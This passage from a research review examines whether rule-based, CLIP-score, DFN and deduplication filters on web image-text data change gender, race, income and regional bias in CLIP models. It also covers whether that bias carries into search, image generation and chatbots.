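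The most useful step would be to drop the broad families and compare models that differ in little besides the filter. The OpenCLIP list has several sets of this kind, all trained on selections from CommonPool:

| Size of candidate pool | Model | Available selections |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million pairs | ViT-B/32 | No filter, basic rules, caption words, image clustering, CLIP score, LAION's method, DataComp |
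| 128 million | ViT-B/32 | The same seven |
| 1.28 billion | ViT-B/16 | The same seven |
| 12.8 billion | ViT-B/16 | DataComp, DFN |
| 12.8 billion | ViT-L/14 | No filter, CLIP score, LAION's method, DataComp, DFN |

The first three rows directly compare rule-based and CLIP-score filters, which the published regression does not do. The 1.28-billion-pair setting would be the most informative, since models trained on the smallest pool are so inaccurate that their association scores may be mostly noise. With only one model for each filter and pool, the result would still be uncertain, but a difference that appeared in all three settings would be hard to dismiss as chance.

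For DFN, the two ViT-B/16 models are the closest match. The DFN version of ViT-L/14 uses a slightly different activation function, the step that transforms numbers between layers. Neither of the last two rows includes a model trained on data selected by the basic rules alone. Reanalysis could therefore show whether DFN leads to higher scores than CLIP-score filtering or no filtering, but couldn't compare DFN with the basic rules.

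A reanalysis could include accuracy as another explanatory factor. However, filters are meant to make models more accurate, so if DFN data raises both accuracy and bias, adjusting for accuracy would hide part of the filter's effect on bias. The adjusted comparison would show only whether DFN models are more biased than equally accurate models trained on other data.

### OpenAI's data compared with LAION's

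A smaller study, *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025), used different measures and got a less clear result. It compared OpenAI's CLIP models with models trained on LAION data. Both datasets in the main comparison have 400 million pairs, and the models come in the same two sizes, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. The study was not designed to test filters, but it gives a rough comparison of a rule-based filter and a learned one, because OpenAI selected its data with a word list and LAION's developers used a CLIP-score threshold.

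Al Sahili and colleagues tested each model on 10,954 portraits from FairFace and on 4,934 pictures from PATA, a collection that shows people in settings such as offices and laboratories. The model chose the closest label for each picture. Some labels referred to crime, while others described a person's warmth ("communion") or competence and assertiveness ("agency"). The researchers then measured how unevenly the harmful labels fell on different groups:

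skew = (higher group's rate ÷ lower group's rate) − 1

If a model gives a crime label to 12% of one group and 8% of another, the skew is 0.5. For race, the skew is the average over every pair of groups. The table shows the mean skew across the three kinds of label, calculated from the published results. It also includes the larger LAION dataset, which has two billion image-text pairs.

| Pictures and model | Gender: OpenAI | Gender: LAION 400M | Gender: LAION 2B | Race: OpenAI | Race: LAION 400M | Race: LAION 2B |
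|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, ViT-B/32 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| FairFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.19 | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| PATA, ViT-B/32 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.31 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| PATA, ViT-L/14 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.66 |

When trained on 400 million pairs, LAION models had higher gender skew and lower racial skew, each in three of the four comparisons. The paper's abstract states the opposite, that LAION data improves gender fairness and increases racial skew. A later section matches the table on gender, so the abstract is probably wrong.

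Crime labels dominate these averages because they are rare, and ratios between small percentages can be large. If a model labels 4% of men and 1% of women as criminals, the skew is 3. If it labels 13% and 10%, the gap is still three percentage points, but the skew is only 0.3. The overall pattern is similar without the crime labels. LAION models have a higher gender skew in all four comparisons and a lower racial skew in three.

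The comparison changes again if we count the total number of harmful labels. On FairFace, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gave crime labels to 13% of the portraits, compared with 3% for the LAION-400M model. It also gave negative labels about warmth to 55% of them, compared with 20% for the LAION model. But the LAION model gave more negative labels about agency, at 35% compared with 20% for OpenAI's. A developer who wanted to minimise harmful labels might choose a different dataset from a developer who wanted to distribute them evenly across groups.

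We can't confidently attribute these differences to the filters. OpenAI never released its data, the two groups of developers collected different web pages and trained their models separately, and each combination of dataset and size has only one model. Still, a learned filter that increased every kind of bias should have produced a clearer pattern. The nearly equal coefficients for the OpenAI and LAION families in the larger study also suggest that the learned filter did not increase every kind of bias.

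The table also allows a comparison of dataset sizes. Al Sahili and colleagues write that every measure of bias worsened when LAION grew from 400 million pairs to two billion, but in the averages above, bias increased in five of eight cases and decreased in three. Other studies also disagree about whether larger datasets increase bias. Ghate and colleagues cite an earlier study of nine CLIP models, by Berg and others, in which models trained on larger datasets tended to show less gender bias. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examined 43 models and found that only those trained on the largest dataset made human-like judgements about traits that nobody can see in a face, such as trustworthiness.

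A stricter filter leaves a smaller dataset, so the effects of filtering and dataset size are easy to confuse. Compared with training on a whole pool, training on a filtered 15% of it changes the mix of image-text pairs and reduces the number of distinct pairs. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third model trained on a random 15% of the same pool.

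## Experiments that train models on filtered and unfiltered data

The main problem with comparing existing models, as Ghate and colleagues had to do, is that the models differ in much besides the filter. Researchers who train their own models can vary the data and keep everything else the same, but such experiments are rare because each filter requires training another large model. In the most informative one, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared data selected by two learned filters with a random sample of the same size.

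### Three datasets of five billion pairs

The candidate pool held 100 billion web pairs. Wang and colleagues had removed harmful images and personal information but had not filtered for quality or language. They then made three training sets of 5 billion pairs each:

- a random sample of English pairs
- English pairs selected with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP model
- pairs selected by a classifier, which the team had trained on the raw web data to tell matching captions from mismatched ones

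They trained a ViT-L on each set with SigLIP, a variant of CLIP training that treats every possible image-caption match as a separate yes-or-no question. The table shows each model's error rates after training on 30 billion examples, or about six passes through its data, except in the last row, which measures representation bias. Lower is better in every row.

| Test | English sample | CLIP filter | Classifier |
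|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, name the object | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| COCO, find the caption | 37.0 | 34.0 | 36.2 |
| Dollar Street, name the object | 49.4 | 51.4 | 47.1 |
| GeoDE, name the object | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Landmarks, name the landmark | 44.2 | 46.4 | 70.2 |
| Dollar Street, guess the location | 72.5 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| GeoDE, guess the country | 68.9 | 78.2 | 86.8 |
| GeoDE, guess the region | 55.8 | 63.7 | 71.3 |
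| Perceived gender | 5.6 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| Perceived race | 45.0 | 43.0 | 56.4 |
| Male default, points above 50% | 31.0 | 14.1 | 35.5 |

Each column describes a single model, and the paper gives no error bars. For a related Google study, *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained smaller SigLIP models three times on each dataset, which gives some idea of the likely noise. Their margins of error were around half a point for naming Dollar Street objects and 0.3 to 1.5 points for guessing GeoDE regions. The differences in guessing locations are therefore much too large to be chance, but the CLIP filter's 0.4-point gain on ImageNet could be mostly noise.

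A rule-based language filter produced the English sample, so the second column shows the effect of adding a CLIP filter to the language filter. The third column is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't state whether they also limited the classifier's selection to English.

### Naming objects and guessing locations

To test whether a model's image vectors encode where a picture comes from, researchers fit a simple classifier to the vectors for ten pictures from each country or region, then use it to guess the location of new pictures. The test doesn't use the text encoder, so it measures what the image encoder has learned about places.

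Both filters made the models much worse at this. On Dollar Street, accuracy fell from 27.5% with the English sample to 17.2% with the CLIP filter and 12.2% with the classifier. Both filtered models also scored lower than the English-sample model at all four earlier points in training that the team tested.

The model trained on the classifier's selection was the best at naming Dollar Street objects, again at all five points in training, but the worst at guessing where the pictures came from. A model can learn that a charcoal burner is a stove without learning what distinguishes a Kenyan kitchen from a Bolivian one. Poor geolocation is therefore evidence that a filter removed variety, but it doesn't show that the model works badly for people in those places.

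The results by income show how a gap between groups can mislead. These are the error rates for naming Dollar Street objects:

| Monthly household income | English sample | CLIP filter | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $200 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 66.7 |
| $200 to $685 | 55.3 | 56.6 | 51.2 |
| $685 to $1,998 | 40.8 | 43.5 | 37.7 |
| Over $1,998 | 34.3 | 37.8 | 32.7 |
| Gap between poorest and richest | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.9 |

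The CLIP filter narrowed the gap between the richest and poorest households, but only because it raised the error more for the richest. The classifier widened the gap while lowering the error for every group. Someone who looked only at the gap would choose the CLIP filter, although the poorest households had the highest error with it.

On GeoDE, however, the classifier raised the error for African pictures from 7.9% to 9.9% and for European ones from 5.2% to 5.5%, so overall accuracy fell and the regional gap grew. The CLIP filter raised the error in all six regions by 0.6 to 1.4 points and slightly narrowed the gap between the best and worst regions.

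### Gender and race

To measure the male default, Wang and colleagues recorded how often each model ranked the label "male" above "female" for random ImageNet pictures. An even split would be 50%. The rate was about 81% for the model trained on the English sample, 64% for the one trained on CLIP-filtered data, and 86% for the one trained on classifier-filtered data.

The size of the CLIP filter's effect is uncertain because the filter's figure moved between 11 and 27 points above 50% during training. But it was below the English sample's figure at every checkpoint, while the classifier's figure was above the English sample's. Dataset size has little influence on this measure. When the team trained ViT-L models on random samples of 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs, the share of "male" answers was 88%, 86% and 86%.

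The result for the CLIP filter is surprising given the audits. Hong and colleagues used the same CLIP model as a filter and found that it kept male-labelled faces at a higher rate than female-labelled ones, so we would expect a stronger male default. However, the two studies used different data pools. Many ImageNet pictures also show no people, so the test may depend more on how captions use gendered words than on whose faces are in the data. Hong and colleagues also found that captions mentioning women passed the filter more often than English captions overall. That would fit a weaker male default, though nobody appears to have tested the connection.

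The perceived-race result is less informative because it is a single error rate for all groups together, so it doesn't show whether a filter made the model worse for one group. A model that is bad at guessing people's race is also not necessarily unfair to them. The CLIP-filtered model's error rate on perceived race rose from 33% to 43% during training, while most other error rates fell.

Wang and colleagues also published no results on association bias for the filtered datasets, so the idea that a learned score favours stereotyped pairs remains untested here. They did test associations between gender and jobs, such as "nurse" against "doctor" and "secretary" against "manager", when they varied the size of the dataset, and found that more data did not weaken them.

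### The conclusion about fairness

Wang and colleagues conclude that filtering with either CLIP or the classifier can hurt diversity and fairness while benefiting Western-centric tasks. The experiment supports the diversity claim well, at least for geolocation. The fairness claim depends on an average that hides most of the pattern described above.

This "fairness" average is 23.8 for the English sample and 24.9 for both the CLIP filter and the classifier. It is the mean of twelve error rates, one each for four income groups, six regions, perceived gender and perceived race. It therefore measures accuracy and does not directly measure the gaps between groups. It also omits the male default, on which the CLIP filter did best by a wide margin.

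The two filters reach nearly the same average error for different reasons. The CLIP filter raised the error for every income group and region, while the classifier's higher average comes entirely from the gender and race tests. Without those two tests, the classifier's average would be 23.3, slightly lower than the random sample's 23.5, and the CLIP filter's would be 24.9.

The claim about Western-centric tasks fits the results for the CLIP filter, which lowered the average error on them from 23.2% to 22.1%, but the average with the classifier was 23.4%. One possible reason is that the team trained the classifier on raw web data, which Fang and colleagues had found to produce poor filters. The classifier's results may therefore reflect the effects of weak filters more than those of DFNs.

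Two learned filters that were applied to the same pool and kept the same number of pairs moved the male default in opposite directions. They also had opposite effects on how well the trained models recognised household objects. Knowing that a filter is learned is therefore not enough to predict its effect on bias.

### What an English-only rule does

A simple rule can cause similar harm. Pouget and colleagues tested the common practice of keeping only pairs with English captions. They trained SigLIP models with a ViT-B/16 image encoder on three versions of WebLI, a large Google dataset of web images and alt-text, using 10 billion examples for each model. The first version had only English pairs, the second had pairs in all languages, and the third had the same pairs as the second but with captions machine-translated into English. The table shows the models' accuracy.

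| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, name the object | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, find the caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Dollar Street, name the object | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE, name the object | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks, name the landmark | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE, guess the region | 32.0 | 40.5 | 41.1 |

The most useful comparison is between the translated and English-only versions, because both have English captions. Neither model learns another language, so the translated version's benefit on Dollar Street and landmarks must come from the additional pictures and what their captions describe. The English-only model, trained without those pictures, misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto.

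The English-only rule also lowered accuracy most for images from poorer households. With English-only data, accuracy on Dollar Street was 29.9% for the poorest group and 62.4% for the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With the translated data, the gap was 27.4 points and average accuracy was higher, whereas the CLIP filter in the DeepMind experiment narrowed the gap without raising average accuracy.

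English-only data gave the best results on ImageNet and COCO, so a developer relying on these standard benchmarks would have kept the rule. The problem also did not show up on Crossmodal-3600, a set of pictures with captions in 36 languages, where the three versions did not differ significantly when all the captions were in English. Pouget and colleagues suspect that tourists took many of the pictures. Twelve of the 100 pictures meant to represent the Arab world show cars.

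Both Google studies tested geolocation with ten examples per place, so we can roughly compare how much accuracy fell with the rule and with the learned filters. The table shows the drop for each filter in percentage points, measured from the untranslated data in all languages for the English-only rule and from the English sample for the learned filters.

| Location test | English-only rule | CLIP filter added to the rule | Classifier |
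|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 4.1 | 10.3 | 15.2 |
| GeoDE, country | 9.9 | 9.4 | 17.9 |
| GeoDE, region | 8.5 | 7.9 | 15.5 |

On GeoDE, the language rule lowered performance about as much as the CLIP filter did, but on Dollar Street the CLIP filter lowered it more than twice as much as the language rule. The models differ in size and training, so small differences in this table mean little. The table also covers only one rule. Neither team tested rules about caption length or image size, which might affect geographic representation less.

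Pouget and colleagues also combined the language rule with a learned filter. They used an internal Google model, trained on data from around the world, to score how well each caption matched its image, and removed about 60% of the pairs based on these scores. They then trained one model on English-only data and another on translated data, using 1 billion of the remaining pairs. The language rule still lowered accuracy in guessing GeoDE regions, which was 22.0% with English-only data and 28.2% with translated data.

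They ran this experiment to check their findings about language, but it also suggests that the learned filter itself reduced accuracy on landmarks. The English-only model scored 28.2% on landmarks with the filter and 43.8% without it, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 70.4% to 67.0%. Part of the landmark loss could come from having fewer distinct pairs. However, when Wang and colleagues randomly reduced 10 billion pairs to 1 billion, their ViT-B model lost only about 4 points on landmarks and 0.3 on GeoDE regions. Most of the drop therefore probably came from which pairs the filter kept.

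Some of the harm from the English-only rule was avoidable. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on translated data for the first five-sixths of its training and on English pairs for the rest. This model matched the English-only model on ImageNet and scored about 2 points higher on landmarks. Training in the reverse order improved landmark accuracy more but lowered the ImageNet score.

None of these tests concerns stereotypes. Pouget and colleagues distinguish cultural diversity from fairness and say they did not study how the two are related. Their results are strong evidence that a rule can increase performance disparity, but provide no evidence on whether rules affect how a model treats men and women.

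### Removing near-duplicates

Developers also use neural networks to remove images that are too similar to one another. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, studied how this affects social bias. They started with the 375 million pairs of LAION-400M that they could still download, all of which had already passed a CLIP-score threshold of 0.3, and used an existing method called SemDeDup:

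1. A CLIP model turns every image into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 50,000 groups.
3. Within each group, images whose vectors are closer than a set distance count as duplicates.
4. From each set of duplicates, the method keeps the image farthest from the centre of the group.

They set the distance threshold to remove half of the pairs. The method doesn't use the captions or assess quality, so any change in bias comes from which images count as similar.

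Slyman and colleagues then trained a ViT-B/16 CLIP model on the full data and another on the remaining half. They tested both on FACET, a set of photographs with labels for 52 kinds of person, mainly occupations, and for apparent gender, skin tone and age. For each kind of person, they measured how much more often the model recognised one group than the other. If a model recognised 80% of the male doctors and 70% of the female ones, the gap would be 10 percentage points. The table also includes FairDeDup, their fairer version of the method.

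| Groups compared | Gap in points | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | Average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| | Largest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| | Largest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| | Largest | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | Average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
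| | Largest | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

SemDeDup increased both gender gaps. It increased the average skin-tone gap but reduced the largest one, and it slightly reduced all four age gaps. General accuracy barely changed, with the right ImageNet label among the model's top five guesses 89.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the full data.

FairDeDup changes only the last step. It keeps the image that best matches the identity least represented in that cluster so far, rather than the image farthest from the centre. The identities are 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, which the researchers described in words and compared with the images using CLIP. In a cluster of doctors who are mostly men, for example, the method would tend to keep a picture of a woman from the next set of near-duplicates. Because it balances identities within each cluster, extra pictures of female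 nurses can't make up for missing pictures of female doctors.

Compared with SemDeDup, this reduced every gap in the table except the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. But the average gender and skin-tone gaps were still slightly larger than with no pruning.

A second test used image search. The researchers ran 240 queries such as "a photo of a smart person" on FairFace and looked at the first 1,000 results for each. For every group, they calculated:

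skew = ln (group's share of the results ÷ group's share of the collection)

A skew of zero means that a group appears in proportion to its numbers. With the full data, the most favoured gender had an average skew of 0.123, or about 13% more pictures than its share. SemDeDup raised this excess to about 17%, and FairDeDup brought it back to 13%. For race, the most favoured group's excess fell from 54% with the full data to 49% with SemDeDup and 45% with FairDeDup. For age, it fell from 27% to 25% with SemDeDup but rose to 34% with FairDeDup.

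Slyman and colleagues also applied the pruning methods to FACET, whose labels they knew. People labelled as feminine, non-binary or another minority gender made up 32.9% of the original images, 31.9% after SemDeDup and 32.3% after FairDeDup. These differences were small but consistent over ten repetitions. If the changes in LAION-400M were similar, a shift of about one percentage point in representation accompanied a 9% increase in the average gender gap.

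The experiment doesn't show whether the larger gender gaps came from the choice of images or from less training. Every model made 16 passes through its data, so the pruned models trained on half as many examples as the full-data model, and no model was trained on a random half for comparison. The comparison between SemDeDup and FairDeDup doesn't have this problem, because both kept half of the data.

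### The DataComp models

Gadre and colleagues came closest to a full comparison of rules and learned filters, since their benchmark applied both to the same pool and trained the same model on each result. These are some of their results for the pool of 1.28 billion pairs:

| Selection | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random quarter | 320 million | 44.7% | 43.4% |
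| Basic rules | 298 million | 51.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 384 million | 57.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIP score and image clustering | 140 million | 63.1% | 53.7% |

The randomly chosen quarter of the data serves as a control, which the experiments on LAION-400M lacked. Comparison with it shows that the basic rules improved accuracy through their choice of pairs, and that filtering by CLIP score improved it more. Fang and colleagues' DFN improved accuracy further in the same setting.

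But the face tests described earlier covered only two models, both trained on data from the largest pool that had been filtered by CLIP score. The tests included no model trained on unfiltered or rule-filtered data for comparison.

The results also depend on the test set. The model trained on DataComp-1B labelled 21% of Black men as women on FairFace, but only 5% on UTKFace, another collection of faces. On FairFace, it also labelled 19% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men as women. Neither model labelled more than 0.2% of any group as animals, an error that earlier researchers found in OpenAI's CLIP.

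Face blurring also makes these results harder to interpret. The DataComp-1B model had to learn about gender from faces that the detector missed, or from clues such as clothing and skin colour, so its errors may reflect the blurring more than the filter.

The more accurate DataComp models had larger income gaps, but this evidence is no clearer, because Gadre and colleagues did not separate the gaps by type of filter. Learned filters produced the more accurate models, so we would expect them to produce larger gaps too. But the CLIP filter in the DeepMind experiment narrowed the income gap, so this expectation may be wrong.

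### The missing comparison

To answer the question directly, a study would need to apply a rule-based filter, a CLIP-score filter and a DFN to the same pool, train a model on each result with the same budget, and test every model for social bias. A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that did this.

Work on new filters still concentrates on accuracy. *Filter Like You Test*, for instance, reports as its main result an ImageNet score of 40.1% on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, 1.9 points above the previous best. Nicolicioiu and colleagues do warn that their method carries social risks, because a model that selects its own training data tends to choose examples that confirm what it has already learned, which could favour popular views over those of minorities.

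Researchers could first test existing models trained on data from the 1.28-billion-pair pool for the male default, associations with occupations, and gaps by income and region. For a full comparison, they would need to train new models on selections of equal size, including one chosen by a DFN and one drawn at random.

Researchers would also need to train each model several times. In the DeepMind experiment, the male default of the CLIP-filtered model fell from 27 to 14 points between the last two checkpoints of a single run. That change is larger than many of the differences between filters that they hope to detect.

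## Whether bias in the data and encoder reaches actual use

Few people use a CLIP model directly. They use image search engines, image generators or chatbots that accept pictures, any of which may contain a CLIP encoder. A biased filter affects these users only if the model learns the skew that the filter adds to the data and the skew still appears when the finished system performs its task. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately.

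### Who appears in LAION-400M

The most detailed evidence on the step from data to model comes from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, published in October 2025. The team had downloaded about 376 million of the dataset's pairs and labelled the people in them as follows:

1. An object detector drew boxes around 277 million people. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 200 million.
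2. Three language models that accept images labelled the apparent gender of people in a sample of three million boxes. The team kept 100,000 of these, mostly ones on which all three models agreed.
3. A smaller classifier learned from those examples and labelled every box as female, male, mixed or unclear.
4. The team repeated the process for seven categories of perceived race or ethnicity.

The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out examples. The race labels are much less certain. Agreement on race was 0.64 between the classifier and human annotators and 0.65 among the annotators themselves, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

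About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. White people appeared in 28%, roughly four times the share of the next-largest group, and more than half of the boxes had no clear racial label. Among pictures whose captions contained crime-related words, men's share was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole, Black people's share was 51% higher, and the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times as high.

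Captions were negative more often for pictures of men (33%) than for pictures of women (21%). But a hate-speech detector gave higher scores to the captions for pictures of women, partly because it flagged sexual text, so which gender had the worse captions depends on the measure.

These skews are in data that a CLIP-score filter had already selected. Nobody labelled the discarded pairs in the same way, so we can't tell how much the filter contributed. The team also applied its classifiers to CC12M and found a broadly similar mix of people. CC12M had the lowest bias in the 131-model comparison, and the mix of people is unlikely to explain why.

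### How closely models follow the data

The team then tested whether these counts predict what models learn. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", it calculated how often pictures with the word in their captions showed women rather than men. It compared this frequency with how much closer a CLIP model places the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men, measured by d, an effect size like the one in an Embedding Association Test.

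A linear fit explained 71% of the variation in d when the test images came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with two other image sets. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, the team used the share of women in generated images instead of d, and a linear fit explained about 64% of the variation.

The paper summarises this as predicting 60–70% of gender bias, but the figure measures how well the data predicts each word's lean towards women or men relative to other words. It would stay the same if a model moved every word towards men by an equal amount. Some shift towards men does seem to occur. Words that appeared about equally often with women and men tended to be closer to men in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion mostly drew men for many categories in which women were the majority in the data.

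The relationship was weak within a set of 59 crime words and another of 42 personality traits. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the tested words with people who weren't White. The gender classifier sometimes based its labels on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. If CLIP relies on the same stereotypes, the data and the model will appear to match more closely than they do.

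This matters for filters because they change the counts. In the earlier invented example, a filter raised women's share of the pictures captioned "nurse" from 80% to 87%, and the fitted line would predict a stronger association between nurses and women. But the line compares different words in one dataset, not the same word before and after filtering. The annotation study didn't test the prediction by training models on both the filtered and unfiltered data.

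Caption wording also affects what a generator learns. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with training pictures from LAION. They measured amplification in percentage points:

amplification = |women's share of generated pictures − 50| − |women's share of training pictures − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points, compared with an average of 12.6. However, captions mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. Captions mentioned gender for about 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. The researchers' prompts, such as "a portrait photo of a mechanic", never mentioned it.

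When Seshadri and colleagues used only training captions that resembled the prompts and didn't mention gender, the average amplification fell to 4.4 points. That average excludes occupations in which the majority gender switched between the data and the output, so it leaves out any that went from mostly women in the data to mostly men in the output. The annotation study found that pattern in many categories.

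Counting the people in the filtered data may therefore overstate a filter's effect on a generator. If a filter discarded many captions like "female mechanic in a repair shop", the data would contain fewer women, but the pictures generated for "a mechanic" might hardly change.

### When a task uses the vectors directly

Image search can use a CLIP model without further training, ranking pictures by how similar their vectors are to the query's. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether intrinsic bias carries over into these rankings. They used two of OpenAI's CLIP models and Salesforce's BLIP-2, with faces of Asian, Black and White women and men.

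One of their experiments used 1,000 face images of Black women. For each image, the researchers measured how much closer its vector was to 25 very pleasant words than to 25 very unpleasant ones, much as in an Embedding Association Test. They then retrieved the 500 closest matches from about 20,000 words, each placed in a neutral sentence, and averaged the pleasantness ratings people had given those words. They calculated the rank correlation between the two scores across the images.

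They repeated this for other groups and models, and in the opposite direction, from text to images. Over 114 analyses, the average correlation was 0.83. Forty-two of these were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. In the four experiments that tested associations between groups and pleasantness, the average correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, so the baseline checks don't account for the high overall average. Images and labels of Black women had the most negative associations, followed by those of Black men, and Asian women had the most positive.

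Some correlation is almost guaranteed, because both scores come from the same vectors and the same similarity measure. The researchers reply that the strength of the correlation varies between groups. In one experiment with BLIP-2, it was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men.

A greater problem for judging filters is that the study calculates each correlation across images or sentences within a single model. It shows that images with more negative associations retrieve more negative words. To connect a filter with search results, we would need to know whether models with more intrinsic bias also produce more biased rankings.

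*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* also reports that larger, better-performing models pass on more bias, but the evidence comes mainly from two models. In one baseline check, the correlation was 0.80 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 0.88 for its larger ViT-L/14. OpenAI trained both on the same data, so filtering can't explain the difference. A higher correlation means only that the rankings follow the vectors more closely, and the vectors themselves could still be less biased.

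DFN data ranks much higher in a different zero-shot test than it did in the 131-model comparison. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models on whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and recorded each model's accuracy on the group it did worst on. That group is often blond men, because most blond people in the pictures are women.

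Models trained on DFN-5B had the highest average accuracy for the worst-off group, at 86.2%. Models trained on DFN-2B averaged 73.3%, below the 81.1% for DataComp-1B, even though the same network filtered both DFN datasets. The models differ in size and design, so these averages don't isolate the filter's effect. But they show that a high intrinsic bias score doesn't always come with poor accuracy for the worst-off group.

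### When developers adapt the encoder

Chatbots that accept pictures usually process CLIP's vectors further before producing an answer. In *From Global to Local* (August 2025), researchers tested whether bias survives this step. From 29 CLIP models, they chose ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model, Phi-3, through a small network that translates image vectors into a form Phi-3 can use. They trained only this connector, first on captioning and then on question answering, using the same data and settings for all ten.

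Before adaptation, they measured how much groups differed in how often each CLIP model found the right caption, and how unevenly groups appeared in its search results. After adaptation, they measured differences between groups in the quality of captions and answers, and links between a person's group and the words the system used. They compared these measures in 28 combinations, mainly for gender and skin tone.

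None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. A model that did better on lighter-skinned people before adaptation didn't reliably do so afterwards.

With only ten models, the study could easily miss a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, a true correlation of 0.5 would reach significance only about 30% of the time. The results are therefore evidence against a strong and general transfer of bias, but a weaker transfer is still possible.

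The researchers' explanation is that the ten systems became more alike as each connector learned to fit the same language model. They measured how similarly the systems arranged a set of pictures relative to one another, and the average similarity rose from 0.940 before adaptation to 0.994 afterwards. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because models with clearly different levels of bias already had a similarity of 0.940, and small remaining differences could still matter.

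Adaptation doesn't erase everything an encoder learned from its data. When Fang and colleagues used two ViT-L encoders in BLIP-2, question-answering accuracy was 48.3% with the one trained on DFN-2B and 45.5% with OpenAI's. They didn't measure bias, but if the training data can still affect accuracy after adaptation, it could affect bias too.

The retrieval and adaptation studies can both be right because they asked different questions:

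| | Retrieval | Captioning and question answering |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers compared | Images or sentences within one model | Ten different CLIP models |
| How the task uses CLIP's vectors | Ranks by them directly | Passes them through a trained connector to a language model |
| Bias in the task | Pleasantness or social group of the retrieved items | Accuracy gaps and links between groups and words |
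| Correlation with bias in the vectors | 0.83 on average | 0.61 at most, none significant |

Earlier experiments that retrained the image model itself also had mixed results. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases could persist even when the new training data didn't contain them. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) also found that models inherit bias, but that fairly small changes to the new data could correct it, often with little loss in performance. The amount of new data may also matter. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023), a CLIP model kept its gender biases after training on COCO but not necessarily after training on the much larger Open Images dataset.

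### When the answer contradicts the vectors

Even the direction of a bias can change between a model's internal vectors and its answer. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four chat models computer-generated pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible. Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe the picture. When told to guess the gender, all four said "male" for at least 88% of the hairdressers, although women hold 92% of hairdressing jobs in the United States.

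The researchers also checked whether the vectors for parts of each picture were closer to words for women or for men. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the vectors in the middle layers were closer to words for women, but the most common answer across the four models was "male", so someone auditing only the vectors would have predicted the wrong answer.

Comparing two of the four models gives a rough test of whether the encoder's origin matters. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL uses an encoder trained on DFN data, while Alibaba trained the encoder for its successor, Qwen2.5-VL, from scratch, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The two models' shares of "female" guesses were the same for nine of the 15 occupations and differed by no more than 11 percentage points for the rest. The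 DFN encoder had no obvious effect on the answers, though this is only one pair of models from one developer.

### How much harm we can infer from a biased filter

The inference is strongest for systems that use CLIP's vectors unchanged, such as image search, automatic tagging or another round of data filtering. If a filter strengthens an association in the vectors, the rankings will probably reflect it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues warn about reusing vectors this way in search, content ranking and automated screening, where the output doesn't pass through a language model that might soften it. The size of the effect is unknown because the retrieval study didn't compare models trained on differently filtered data.

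We can predict fairly well from an image generator's training data which occupations its output will skew towards women or men, but not how far the output as a whole will skew towards men. The inference is weakest after adaptation, as in chatbots and captioning systems, where we can infer very little from a biased filter and may not even be able to predict which group will do worse.

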